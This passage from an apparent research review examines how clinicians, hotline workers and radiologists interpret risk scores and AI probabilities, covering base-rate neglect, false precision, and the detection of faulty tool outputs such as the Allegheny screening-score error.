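Professionals also misread probabilities. The review cites a study of a map on which deeper shades meant a higher probability of rain. A third of the professional weather forecasters who used it thought deeper shades meant more rain. In another study, users from emergency management, farming, water and energy looked at maps of the temperature outlook. Grey showed the probability of near-normal temperatures, but almost half of the users thought it meant that temperatures would be normal.

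Most studies would miss this mistake because their participants are told in advance that the graphic shows uncertainty. An operator glancing at a screen gets no such hint, so these studies probably understate the problem.

A pilot could misread the 95% circle around an aircraft's estimated position as a limit on where the aircraft can be, when the aircraft is outside it one time in 20.

### Forgetting how rare the condition is

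The best-documented misreading concerns the *base rate*, which is how common a condition is among all the cases considered. It matters most when a tool flags a case and the operator knows roughly how accurate the flags are.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients are ill. The tool flags 18 of those 20, and it also flags 88 of the 980 who are well. Of the 106 flagged patients, 18 are ill, so a flagged patient's chance of illness is about 17%.

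If a tool flags 106 patients and 18 of them are ill, a flagged patient has about a 17% chance of being ill. Many people would guess something closer to 90%, because the tool flags 18 of the 20 patients who are ill. They confuse the share of ill patients who are flagged with the share of flagged patients who are ill.

A flag is still strong evidence of illness. The tool flags 90% of ill patients and 9% of well ones, so an ill patient is ten times as likely to be flagged as a well one. This factor of ten is the *likelihood ratio*. But well patients outnumbered ill ones by 49 to 1 before the tool ran, so among flagged patients the well still outnumber the ill by about five to one.

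*Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* gives the general rule, which is Bayes' formula. If $D$ means that the patient has the disease and $T$ that the test is positive, then

$$P(D\mid T)=\frac{P(T\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(T\mid D)\,P(D)+P(T\mid \text{not }D)\,P(\text{not }D)}.$$

The top line is the share of the 1,000 patients who are ill and have a flag (18), and the bottom line is the share who have a flag, ill or not (106).

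A flagged patient is more likely to be ill on a ward where illness is common. If 200 of 1,000 patients are ill and the tool performs as before, it flags 180 of them and about 72 of the 800 who are well. A flagged patient there has a 71% chance of being ill.

The base rate matters even when a tool reports a probability and no flag. A well-calibrated probability already includes the base rate, so an operator who lowers it because the disease is rare counts the rarity twice. But calibration depends on where the developers got their data. A tool built on data from the ward where 200 in 1,000 were ill would show 71% for these patients, but the correct figure on the ward where 20 in 1,000 are ill would be 17%. An operator who knows that the tool was built on a much sicker population has a good reason to distrust the number.

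### Doctors and base rates

For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues gave this kind of problem to 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Participants had to estimate how likely a person with a positive result was to have the disease.

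In 1,000 people, the test would flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so a person who tests positive has a 2% chance of being ill. Respondents asked for this probability gave a median answer of 95%, and experienced doctors gave the same median as doctors still in training.

The survey also described realistic patients and let the practitioners estimate the base rate themselves, which they set far too high. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors, their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5%, when the evidence put it at 0.2–0.3%. After a positive mammogram, their estimate was 50%, when the true figure was 3–9%.

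Morgan and colleagues compared practitioners' estimates before and after each test to calculate how strongly they had treated the result as evidence. For a urine culture, the median likelihood ratio was 9, which is what the evidence supports. For an exercise test of the heart, it was 21, although the evidence supports a value between 2 and 2.7. For a negative mammogram, the median estimate was 5% both before and after the test. The practitioners sometimes judged the strength of a test quite well, but their initial estimates were wrong in every scenario.

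Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, put the artificial question to 414 family doctors in Istanbul, who did no better. Their median answer was again 95%. They were most accurate about a positive COVID-19 test, estimating a 99% chance of infection when the correct figure was 95.4%. Ataç and colleagues credit the health ministry's regular information about the disease. Another likely reason is that the chance of infection in that scenario was already about half before the test, so ignoring the base rate caused only a small error.

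Surgeons' reasoning depends on the case. For *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026), Parisien, Drost and colleagues gave 142 surgeons up to eight cases, each with four possible answers. The best answer started from how likely the condition was and adjusted for the new evidence. In a case about the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, only 11% gave a low starting probability its proper weight against a positive CT scan. In another case, half of the surgeons chose the best answer. Overall, 85% chose the best answer at least once and nobody chose it every time, so most could reason this way but did so inconsistently.

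These results may overstate how well surgeons understand the number. Most of the surgeons worked in teaching settings, and they only had to recognise the right answer when they saw it. Parisien and colleagues expect ordinary practice to be worse.

The problem persists partly because medical students may learn the theory but rarely practise it on patients. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality notes a lack of training in probability as part of clinical work.

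### When the tool has the wrong base rate too

A tool can overestimate how common a disease is if its training data contain too many cases of it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people work with such a tool.

The researchers recruited 46 members of the public in Britain to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They told participants that colds are extremely common, influenza is common and dengue is very rare in Europe. On each trial, participants saw a list of symptoms and chose a disease, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their answer. They did this 60 times with an AI trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and 60 times with one trained on about 90% dengue cases. For each AI, the researchers picked 30 cases it had got right and 30 it had got wrong, so both seemed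 equally accurate.

Before seeing any advice, people sensibly chose dengue less often than a cold, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold. The balanced AI shifted their answers towards colds. After advice from the unbalanced AI, the odds of choosing dengue over a cold were about twice what they would have been if it had shifted answers as the balanced AI did. Over the trials, people who worked with the unbalanced AI also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice.

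The unbalanced AI's preference for dengue influenced participants even though they didn't seem to trust it. When their first answer was wrong and the unbalanced AI was right, they switched to its answer only 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the balanced AI. When their first answer was right and the unbalanced AI was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the balanced AI.

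Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the AI's bias and people's neglect of base rates reinforce each other. The experiment supports this only tentatively, because the analyses of base rates were exploratory and the researchers accept that people may simply have anchored on the AI's answers. Someone who repeatedly sees "dengue" might also reasonably suspect that it is unusually common in this group of patients. The AI also named a disease rather than reporting a probability, so a biased probability could have a smaller or larger effect.

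The drift in people's own first answers is the worrying result for someone who receives a risk score. An operator who forms a judgement before looking at the number would usually have an independent check on it. That check is weaker if months of seeing inflated numbers have already changed the operator's sense of what is normal.

### Decimal places

A risk of 18.3% usually isn't based on a better measurement than a risk of 18%, although it looks more precise. If 180 of 1,000 similar patients deteriorated, chance variation alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15.6% to 20.4%. A developer would need records of roughly 2.3 million similar patients to justify reporting one decimal place.

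Different calculators can also disagree by much more than their decimal places suggest. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (Witteman, 2011) gives the example of a 55-year-old woman who looks up her ten-year risk of breast cancer. One website put it at 2.1% and another at 5.05399%.

People sometimes treat extra digits as a sign of knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes an experiment in which people judged supposed geography experts to be more confident when their answers had more digits. In a second experiment, volunteers guessing prices with suggestions from an audience preferred advisers who said something like $63 to those who said $60. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* applies this to financial advisers, who may seem more reliable if they cite a return of 6.4%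 rather than 6%.

Adding decimals to a risk estimate can make it less believable and harder to remember. Witteman's experiment used a risk calculator to give 3,422 American adults an invented estimate of their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. Some saw 2%, and others saw a figure with up to three decimals, such as 2.133%. Of those who saw the whole number, 52% found it highly believable and 93% could later repeat it exactly. Of those who saw three decimals, 42% found the number highly believable and only 43% could repeat it exactly.

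Participants then compared two estimates with different numbers of decimals. Most (62%) thought they were equally precise, 25% thought the longer number was more precise, and 13% chose the shorter one. Twenty percent called the longer number scientific, and 11% said the same of the shorter one. So a minority of people read decimals as precision, but they don't necessarily find the number more believable.

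*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* suggests that people take precision as a cue to expertise unless it seems unwarranted, which would reconcile these results. Someone might well know that an item costs $63, but nobody can know a person's lifetime risk of cancer to a thousandth of a per cent, and some participants may have sensed that.

Extra digits can also make a number harder to understand. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) gave readers news stories with either exact or round figures. Those who read the round figures were better at approximating the exact values afterwards.

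Even so, Microsoft's design guidance recommends using finer numbers to convey that a system performs well. Its more important advice is to match the precision on the screen to the precision of the system. These experiments tested students, volunteers or the general public, but a doctor who uses the same calculator every day might learn to ignore its decimals or come to rely on them.

### Confidence in the answer and chance of the event

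Some tools show a second percentage, labelled "confidence", which is easy to mistake for the risk itself. Suppose a nurse's screen reads "risk of deterioration 18%, confidence 95%". The 95% might be the probability that the true risk lies within some range around 18%. It isn't the patient's chance of deteriorating, so a nurse who called the emergency team because of it would be responding to the certainty of the estimate. A patient with a 1% risk could have the same 95% confidence.

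The confusion can also make a patient at risk seem safe. Suppose a tool sorts patients into "stable" and "will deteriorate" and displays "stable, 82% confident". If its confidence is well calibrated, this patient has the same 18% risk of deterioration as before. A nurse whose threshold for acting is a 10% risk should call the team, but could easily find "stable" reassuring and move on to the next bed.

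People misread the number partly because "confidence" can describe how probable the event is, how narrow the estimate is or how often the tool has been right, and an operator who sees only the word can't tell which it means. For example, a forecast that a risk is between 5% and 40% is more likely to be right than one that it is between 17% and 19%, but it sounds less confident.

The closest evidence from professionals comes from the survey by Morgan and colleagues, in which American practitioners answered 95% when asked for the chance that a patient was ill. The test in that question correctly cleared 95% of healthy people, so many of them apparently mistook that figure for the patient's chance of illness. They could equally have neglected the base rate, which would lead to the same answer.

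Members of the public sometimes take a probability to be the share of forecasters who expect the event. When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people to explain a 30% chance of rain in their own words, several in New York and Berlin said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists believed it would rain.

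## Can people tell when the number is wrong?

The evidence on whether people notice wrong numbers is mixed. Workers on a child-protection hotline often made sensible decisions despite faulty risk scores. In experiments, clinicians followed faulty outputs and did worse than they would have done alone. The hotline workers had better evidence to check the scores against, but gaps in the study may also make their decisions look better than they were.

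### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to screen each report in, which starts an investigation, or screen it out. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score to help them decide. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as a support for professional judgement, not a replacement for it.

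*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains how the first version worked. One statistical model estimated the probability that a child would be placed outside the home after an investigation, and another estimated the probability that someone would report the child again. Both used public records on everyone connected with the report, such as earlier child-welfare cases, benefits, criminal justice and mental health. The software converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of the cases, and showed the worker the highest score for any child from either model. For example, if one child scored 9 for placement and 15 for a new report, and a brother scored 17 and 12, the worker would see 17.

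If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool also labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". The worker could then screen it out only with a supervisor's approval. A report could show a score of 20 without the label if the 20 came from the other model. The tool therefore gave only a score for most reports, but made a recommendation for those with the label.

Some of the scores were wrong because the database sometimes returned a zero in place of the real value when the tool looked up a family's records. The model could therefore treat a family with three earlier cases as having none. The Associated Press reported in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) that the fault lasted more than two years and that the county has since fixed it.

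The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Their fullest count is in a 2022 reanalysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It covers 10,946 reports from the tool's first 17 months, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation. The displayed score was correct for only 22% of them. It was too low for 53% and too high for 24%. Most of the errors were small, but they often removed the label. Of 2,849 reports that should have had it, 1,958 didn't, while only 41 had it by mistake. (A few of the mismatches have an innocent cause, because people's recorded roles in a case can change after the call.)

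The workers paid attention to the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the workers screened in about 45% of reports both before and after getting it, but chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score called for the label, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

But the workers didn't rely on the score alone. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. The investigations suggest they were right to, because the county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. So the workers avoided many of the omission errors that the fault could have caused.

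Screeners did less well with wrong labels. They screened out 43% of the reports labelled by mistake, overriding the label, compared with 34% of all labelled reports. The difference is small and rests on very few cases. If the 43% comes from about 41 reports, as the reanalysis suggests, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 28% to 58%.

### What the workers knew, and what the study can't show

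The workers had two sources of information that the fault didn't affect. They had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a main reason for the good decisions. Many of the workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a family from the raw records. It is not known whether people hired later would do as well.

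The errors were not random, which is a harder problem. A lookup that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family whose real value is zero, so the fault must have mostly affected families with a history. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case. Neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault to study it further.

In their reanalysis, they compared reports that had the same correct score, allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of screening in were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low, and the odds that an investigation then led to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high. If the workers had simply seen through the fault, they would have treated these reports like the others. These families were apparently in more trouble than even the correct score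 indicated. Some of what looks like correcting the tool may therefore have been workers responding to an alarming call, as they would have done whatever the screen showed.

The right decision is good for the children, but it is weaker evidence that people can spot a wrong number. Neither paper shows that a worker looked at a score and realised it was wrong. A worker can make the right decision about a family without suspecting a fault, which may be why this one lasted so long.

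The evidence on scores that were too high is less encouraging. Reports that were labeled by mistake had higher odds of being screened in, and the resulting investigations seemed less likely to lead to anything. There were only 41 such reports, so Fogliato and colleagues treat this only as a hint of automation bias. The hint appears where the tool made a recommendation, but overriding it also required a supervisor's permission, and the data can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the inconvenience.

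These records leave two other gaps. The county learned how a case turned out only if it investigated, so a child in danger whose report a worker screened out may not appear in the results. And a "correct" score here is only what the model would have produced from the right inputs, which could still be a poor estimate of the danger to a particular child.

In a similar accident, Maryland courts sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended, and Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied how judges responded. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but went along with ones that were too low for violent offences. The hotline workers were better at catching numbers that were too low, so the direction of error that professionals catch more easily evidently differs between settings.

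### Clinicians who followed faulty outputs

In an experiment, the researchers choose which outputs are wrong, so they avoid the problem of non-random faults. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

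In one trial, clinicians diagnosed two patients unaided and then six with an AI model. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the model scored each disease from 0 to 100, which makes it fairly close to a quantity-only tool. The researchers had deliberately biased the model used for three of the six patients. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

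The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time when unaided. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the drop. Although the unaided cases always came first, according to The Hospitalist, accuracy rose with the ordinary model in the same later cases.

About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. With the biased model, the map sometimes highlighted signs of low bone density, which are irrelevant to whether an old person has pneumonia. This should have revealed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. It fell less than in the group without heat maps, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

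This result is from 2023 and the models are dated, but their age matters less here because the researchers planted the errors to see how clinicians would respond. These clinicians had plenty of independent evidence, so access to evidence can't fully explain the hotline workers' success.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment, in which 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. An AI aid offered its own answer for each recording. The researchers told everyone that the aid had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had set its answers by hand so that it got steadily worse. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third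 and none of the last ten.

The aid answered only "normal" or "abnormal", so the experiment is indirect evidence about quantities. Such an aid might label both a 55% risk and a 95% risk "abnormal", while someone who saw the percentages could treat them differently. Numbers can also be slightly wrong, and the experiment couldn't test errors of that kind because each answer was either right or wrong.

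Participants' accuracy with the aid fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The aid was always wrong in the last block, so participants who simply obeyed it would have scored 0%, but rejecting it only 58% of the time is not much better than tossing a coin. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants did worse than the aid alone. In the other three, they did better than the aid but worse than people judging without it.

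When asked afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the aid had become less reliable. Even when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, only 18 reported a drop in reliability. As an extra clue, the researchers had taken the picture on the screen and the sound in the last block from different recordings, so the two didn't match.

Other studies in medicine have found both overreliance on AI and distrust of it. In the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 10 of the 57 studies described people relying on AI too much or showing related biases. The review also found clinicians dismissing alerts and losing trust after seeing errors, even when the system was performing as expected.

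### Judging before seeing the answer

A common proposal, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*, is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's answer. They then have something to compare that answer with, and it can't influence their first look at the evidence. In a test by Schlicker and colleagues, half the participants classified each recording, then saw the aid's answer and classified the recording again. The other half saw the aid's answer from the start.

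Judging first didn't help. In the last block, the participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who hadn't. With 24 people in each group, this isn't good evidence that judging first does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that it protects people either. Fogliato and colleagues also describe earlier results on this technique as mixed.

Participants' unaided first answers did not become measurably less accurate over the four blocks, so they could still hear the difference between a normal heart and an abnormal one. But after seeing the aid's answer, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Their confidence in their first answers had dropped by the third block, while their trust in the aid did not drop measurably until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants blamed themselves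 for a series of disagreements with the aid.

A little arithmetic makes this more understandable. Suppose that a doctor is right about a share $a$ of recordings, the aid is right about a share $r$, and their mistakes are unrelated. With only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens with probability

$$a(1-r)+(1-a)r.$$

In a block of ten recordings, a doctor who is right 80% of the time should expect to disagree with the aid about three times when it is 90% reliable, four times when it is 60% reliable and five times when it is 50% reliable. The doctor has no answer key, so an increase from three disagreements to four or five could easily be bad luck or a run of difficult recordings, and someone who has just read that the aid is 96% accurate has a reason to think so. The last block should produce eight disagreements, which is much harder to explain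 that way, but by then the participants had already come to doubt themselves.

An independent judgement is useful only if the person is willing to act on it. The procedure might work better if people knew how accurate they were without the aid, or if a disagreement led to a second opinion instead of the person choosing alone between the two answers, but the experiment tested neither change.

### What makes an error detectable

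The most useful evidence for an operator comes from a different source than the number. The hotline worker who had heard the call had some independent evidence. A nurse who compares a risk score with the vital signs on the chart has much less, because the score came from the same chart and a wrong entry would affect both.

This evidence also has to be good enough to reveal an error of the size in question. Imagine that an aircraft's computer normally places it within 0.3 miles of its true distance from the planned track, 95% of the time, and that the pilots can check this against a beacon that is normally accurate to within 0.4 miles. If the two errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the two readings will normally differ by up to

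$$\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5 \text{ miles}.$$

The pilots will usually see nothing unusual if a fault moves the computer's estimate by 0.3 miles, but they can't miss a shift of three miles if they look.

Large errors are easier to notice than small ones in probabilities too. If a ward's tool shows 18% for patients whose real risk is 12%, the hospital would have to follow roughly 300 of them to have a good chance of discovering the error from their outcomes. But a nurse can tell at once that 2% is too low for a patient who is grey and gasping for breath.

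The hotline data partly fit this. Workers screened in high-risk reports at about the same rate even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. But a large error can go unnoticed if the wrong number is believable. Many 80-year-olds in respiratory failure do have pneumonia, so when a biased model gives them a high pneumonia score, the result isn't obviously absurd.

Showing the inputs can make an error easier to find, especially if the inputs themselves are wrong. A hotline worker who saw "earlier cases: 0" next to the score and knew the family had three would have spotted the error at once. Accidents in aviation and radiotherapy have also begun with a wrong input. In the vehicle-selection experiment, students could compare the scores with a map, and they were right more than nine times out of ten about whether the information was accurate.

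Jabbour's heat maps don't contradict this, because they showed something other than the inputs. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model, and the clinician still has to work out how the model used that part and whether that was reasonable. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. "Earlier cases: 0" needs no interpretation, since it is either true or false. De-Arteaga and colleagues worry, though, that workers shown a neat summary of the inputs might have trusted it and stopped opening the original records. If so, displaying the inputs would have made the fault more harmful.

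Checking takes time, and the hotline workers had enough to look through a family's records. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite links time pressure and complicated tasks to heavier reliance on a machine. But time helps only if people have other information to check the number against. Schlicker's participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, but they had no patient to examine and no other test results to consult.

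Skill also matters, because it determines how reliable a person's own judgement is. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, participants diagnosed ear infections with an aid that was right 86% of the time. Medical students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely both to follow the aid when it was wrong and to ignore it when it was right. But experience is only partial protection, since wrong suggestions badly misled even very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the first ten suggestions in that study were always correct, to establish the system's credibility, which may help to explain the result.

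### When errors are rare

All of these experiments used aids that were often wrong. Half of the AI outputs in Jabbour's study came from a biased model, and the heart-sound aid was wrong on half of the recordings overall. A tool that a hospital has tested and bought should be wrong far less often, which creates a different problem for the people who oversee it.

Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 numbers are wrong, and that a good operator rejects 80% of the wrong numbers and only 5% of the right ones. The operator catches four of the five errors but also rejects about 50 of the 995 right numbers, so only about 7% of the rejections are justified. This is the base-rate problem again, with wrong numbers in place of ill patients. If the same operator worked with less reliable tools, a larger share of the rejections would be justified.

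| Wrong numbers per 1,000 | Errors caught | Good numbers rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

An operator who looks well calibrated in an experiment with many errors could therefore be a nuisance on a real ward, even with the same ability. The operator may also get worse at spotting errors. A nurse who sees 20 scores a shift will meet a wrong one about once every ten shifts. Most of the nurse's doubts about the tool will prove unfounded, so it would be natural to stop doubting it.

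People probably don't catch 80% of wrong numbers while rejecting only 5% of right ones. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment mostly with nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the right ones. If they treated 1,000 numbers the same way and five were wrong, they would catch two or three errors and reject about 166 correct numbers.

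In the 2022 data, 932 reports to the hotline had the "mandatory" label, and 41 of those labels were mistakes. If the override rates from the 2020 paper apply to them, the workers overrode about 18 wrong labels and 300 correct ones. These figures are only approximate because the two papers use somewhat different data. Overriding a correct label isn't necessarily a mistake, because the score was never meant to settle the decision, and a worker might know that someone had investigated the family last month. But when people override many correct labels, a high override rate is a poor measure of whether they are catching errors.

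Whether 50 needless rejections are too many depends on what happens after a rejection. In the example, rejecting numbers is worthwhile if the benefit of catching one error exceeds the harm of about 12 needless rejections. That standard is easy to meet if rejecting a risk score only means taking the patient's pulse again. If it means replacing the tool's estimate with a guess, the harm from losing 50 good numbers could outweigh the benefit of catching four errors. Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its recommendations, but their adjustments made the final decisions worse. Participants in the heart-sound study also did worse than the aid in the one block where it was reliable.

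For this reason, it makes sense to have operators check doubtful numbers before replacing them, and to have somebody else look for faults in the tool. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor results for many patients at once. In the Allegheny case, for example, a worker looking at one family had little reason to suspect a zero, since plenty of families have no history. The fault showed up clearly when De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how often each input had been zero on the live system and in the recalculated records.

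## How well do people combine the number with what they already know?

The operator has to combine even a correct number with other evidence. In one large experiment, radiologists received probabilities from an AI that was more accurate than most of them, but their diagnoses did not improve on average. They gave the AI's probabilities too little weight. They also seem to have counted some evidence twice, because the probabilities were based on the same X-rays they were reading. Newer studies also find that people underweight AI, but in some of them the AI still helped a great deal.

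### X-rays in four conditions

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to show how probable they thought it was and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two findings: airspace opacity, a patch where something other than air fills the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it.

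The AI, CheXpert, showed a probability for each finding and gave no advice. Its developers had trained it on about 224,000 X-rays, and it used only the image. Radiologists normally also know the patient's symptoms, which can help them interpret the image. For example, an opacity could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely.

The experiment therefore varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). They saw the X-ray in all four conditions. This two-by-two design measures the effect of each kind of information and whether one changes the effect of the other.

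Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so the researchers compared each radiologist's own readings across conditions. In the largest group, 159 radiologists read 60 patients' cases once each, 15 in each of four conditions. Another 33 read each of their 60 cases in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. They seem to have forgotten them, because their probabilities moved towards the AI's when it was on the screen but not towards an AI probability they had seen in an earlier session. The last 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

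Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the judgment of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital. The radiologists read every case with the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with these experts, who could be wrong.

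### No gain on average

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's own would have raised that figure to 88%.

The radiologists paid attention to the AI. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between their answers and the AI's by about 18%, but their answers got no closer to the experts'. Without the AI or the history, their probabilities differed from the experts' by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The AI increased this gap by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The history reduced it by 0.9 points, so the radiologists could use information that the AI didn't have.

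The average combines gains and losses that roughly cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a probability below 20% that a finding was present, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the scale. Very few cases had a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about the AI's effect when it gives a high probability.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because they sorted cases by the radiologist's own reading without the AI. A radiologist who happened to read a case unusually well would probably do worse when reading it again, with or without the AI. Sorting by the AI's probability avoids this problem.

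A person who combined evidence perfectly would never expect to do worse after seeing another number, because they could ignore it if it was uninformative. Uncertain probabilities did make the radiologists perform worse, so they must have been making some mistake in how they used them.

### Combining evidence with odds

The correct rule is easiest to see in odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

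$$\text{new odds}=\text{base-rate odds}\times LR_{\text{own}}\times LR_{\text{AI}\mid\text{own}}.$$

People get the last term wrong. It is the AI's likelihood ratio among patients who look the same to the doctor, not among patients in general, so it measures how much the AI adds to what the doctor has already seen.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A doctor sees a suspicious shadow in 80 of the 100 ill patients and 180 of the 900 well ones, so a shadow has a likelihood ratio of 4 (80% divided by 20%). Of the 260 patients with a shadow, 80 (31%) are ill.

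Suppose that an AI's output also has a likelihood ratio of 4, because it appears for 80% of ill patients and 20% of well ones. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's, it appears for 64 of the 80 ill patients with a shadow and 36 of the 180 well ones. A patient with both signs then has a 64% chance of being ill, or odds of 1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9.

But the AI might be detecting the same shadow. It would then give this output for all 260 of these patients, 80 of whom are ill. The correct probability would still be 31%, because the output adds nothing to what the doctor already knows and its likelihood ratio among these patients is 1. In practice, the overlap is usually partial. If the ratio were 2, for example, the correct probability would be 47%.

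The tool is equally accurate in all three cases, and its output looks the same. A doctor who knows how accurate the tool is, but not how much its evidence overlaps with their own, can't tell whether the answer is 31% or 64%.

### Two errors

Agarwal and colleagues describe how the radiologists combined evidence with a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. It uses logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

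$$\log(\text{reported odds})=b\,\log(LR_{\text{AI}})+d\,\log(\text{own odds}).$$

Here "own odds" are the odds the radiologist would give without the AI, which already include the base rate. Someone who combines evidence correctly has $b=d=1$ and uses the AI's likelihood ratio among patients who look the same to them. The model allows for two errors. In automation neglect, $b$ is smaller than $d$, so the person gives the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. In what the paper calls signal dependence neglect, the person uses the AI's likelihood ratio among all patients, as if the AI's evidence were separate from their own, and so counts shared evidence twice.

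Automation neglect alone can't make the AI harmful. Suppose the doctor at 31% acts only if their estimate reaches 50%, and the AI's evidence is independent, so the right answer is 64%. If the doctor gives the AI half its proper weight, they reach 47% and don't act. They miss the benefit of the AI but make the same decision they would have made without it. If they give it three quarters of its proper weight, they reach 56% and rightly act.

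The same reasoning works for any threshold. A person who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction and never goes past the right answer. If they cross the threshold, someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have crossed it too. (The proof assumes that people give their own evidence its full weight, so that $d=1$.)

Double counting can do harm by pushing a doctor's estimate past the threshold for acting. Suppose that threshold is 50%. If the AI's number reflects only what the doctor already saw, the right estimate is 31% and the doctor shouldn't act. A doctor who treats the number as independent evidence arrives at 64% and acts, though they would have made the right decision without the AI.

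Treating the AI's number as independent evidence can even move people in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on a scan and thinks it is 60% likely to be a real finding. The base rate is 10%, and the AI says 25%. Taken alone, the AI's number is evidence for the finding because it is well above the base rate, and a radiologist who treated it as independent of their own reading would go from 60% to 82%. But if the AI usually gives a much higher probability when a shadow this clear is a real finding, then 25% is evidence against it, and the radiologist should go below 60%.

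### What the radiologists did

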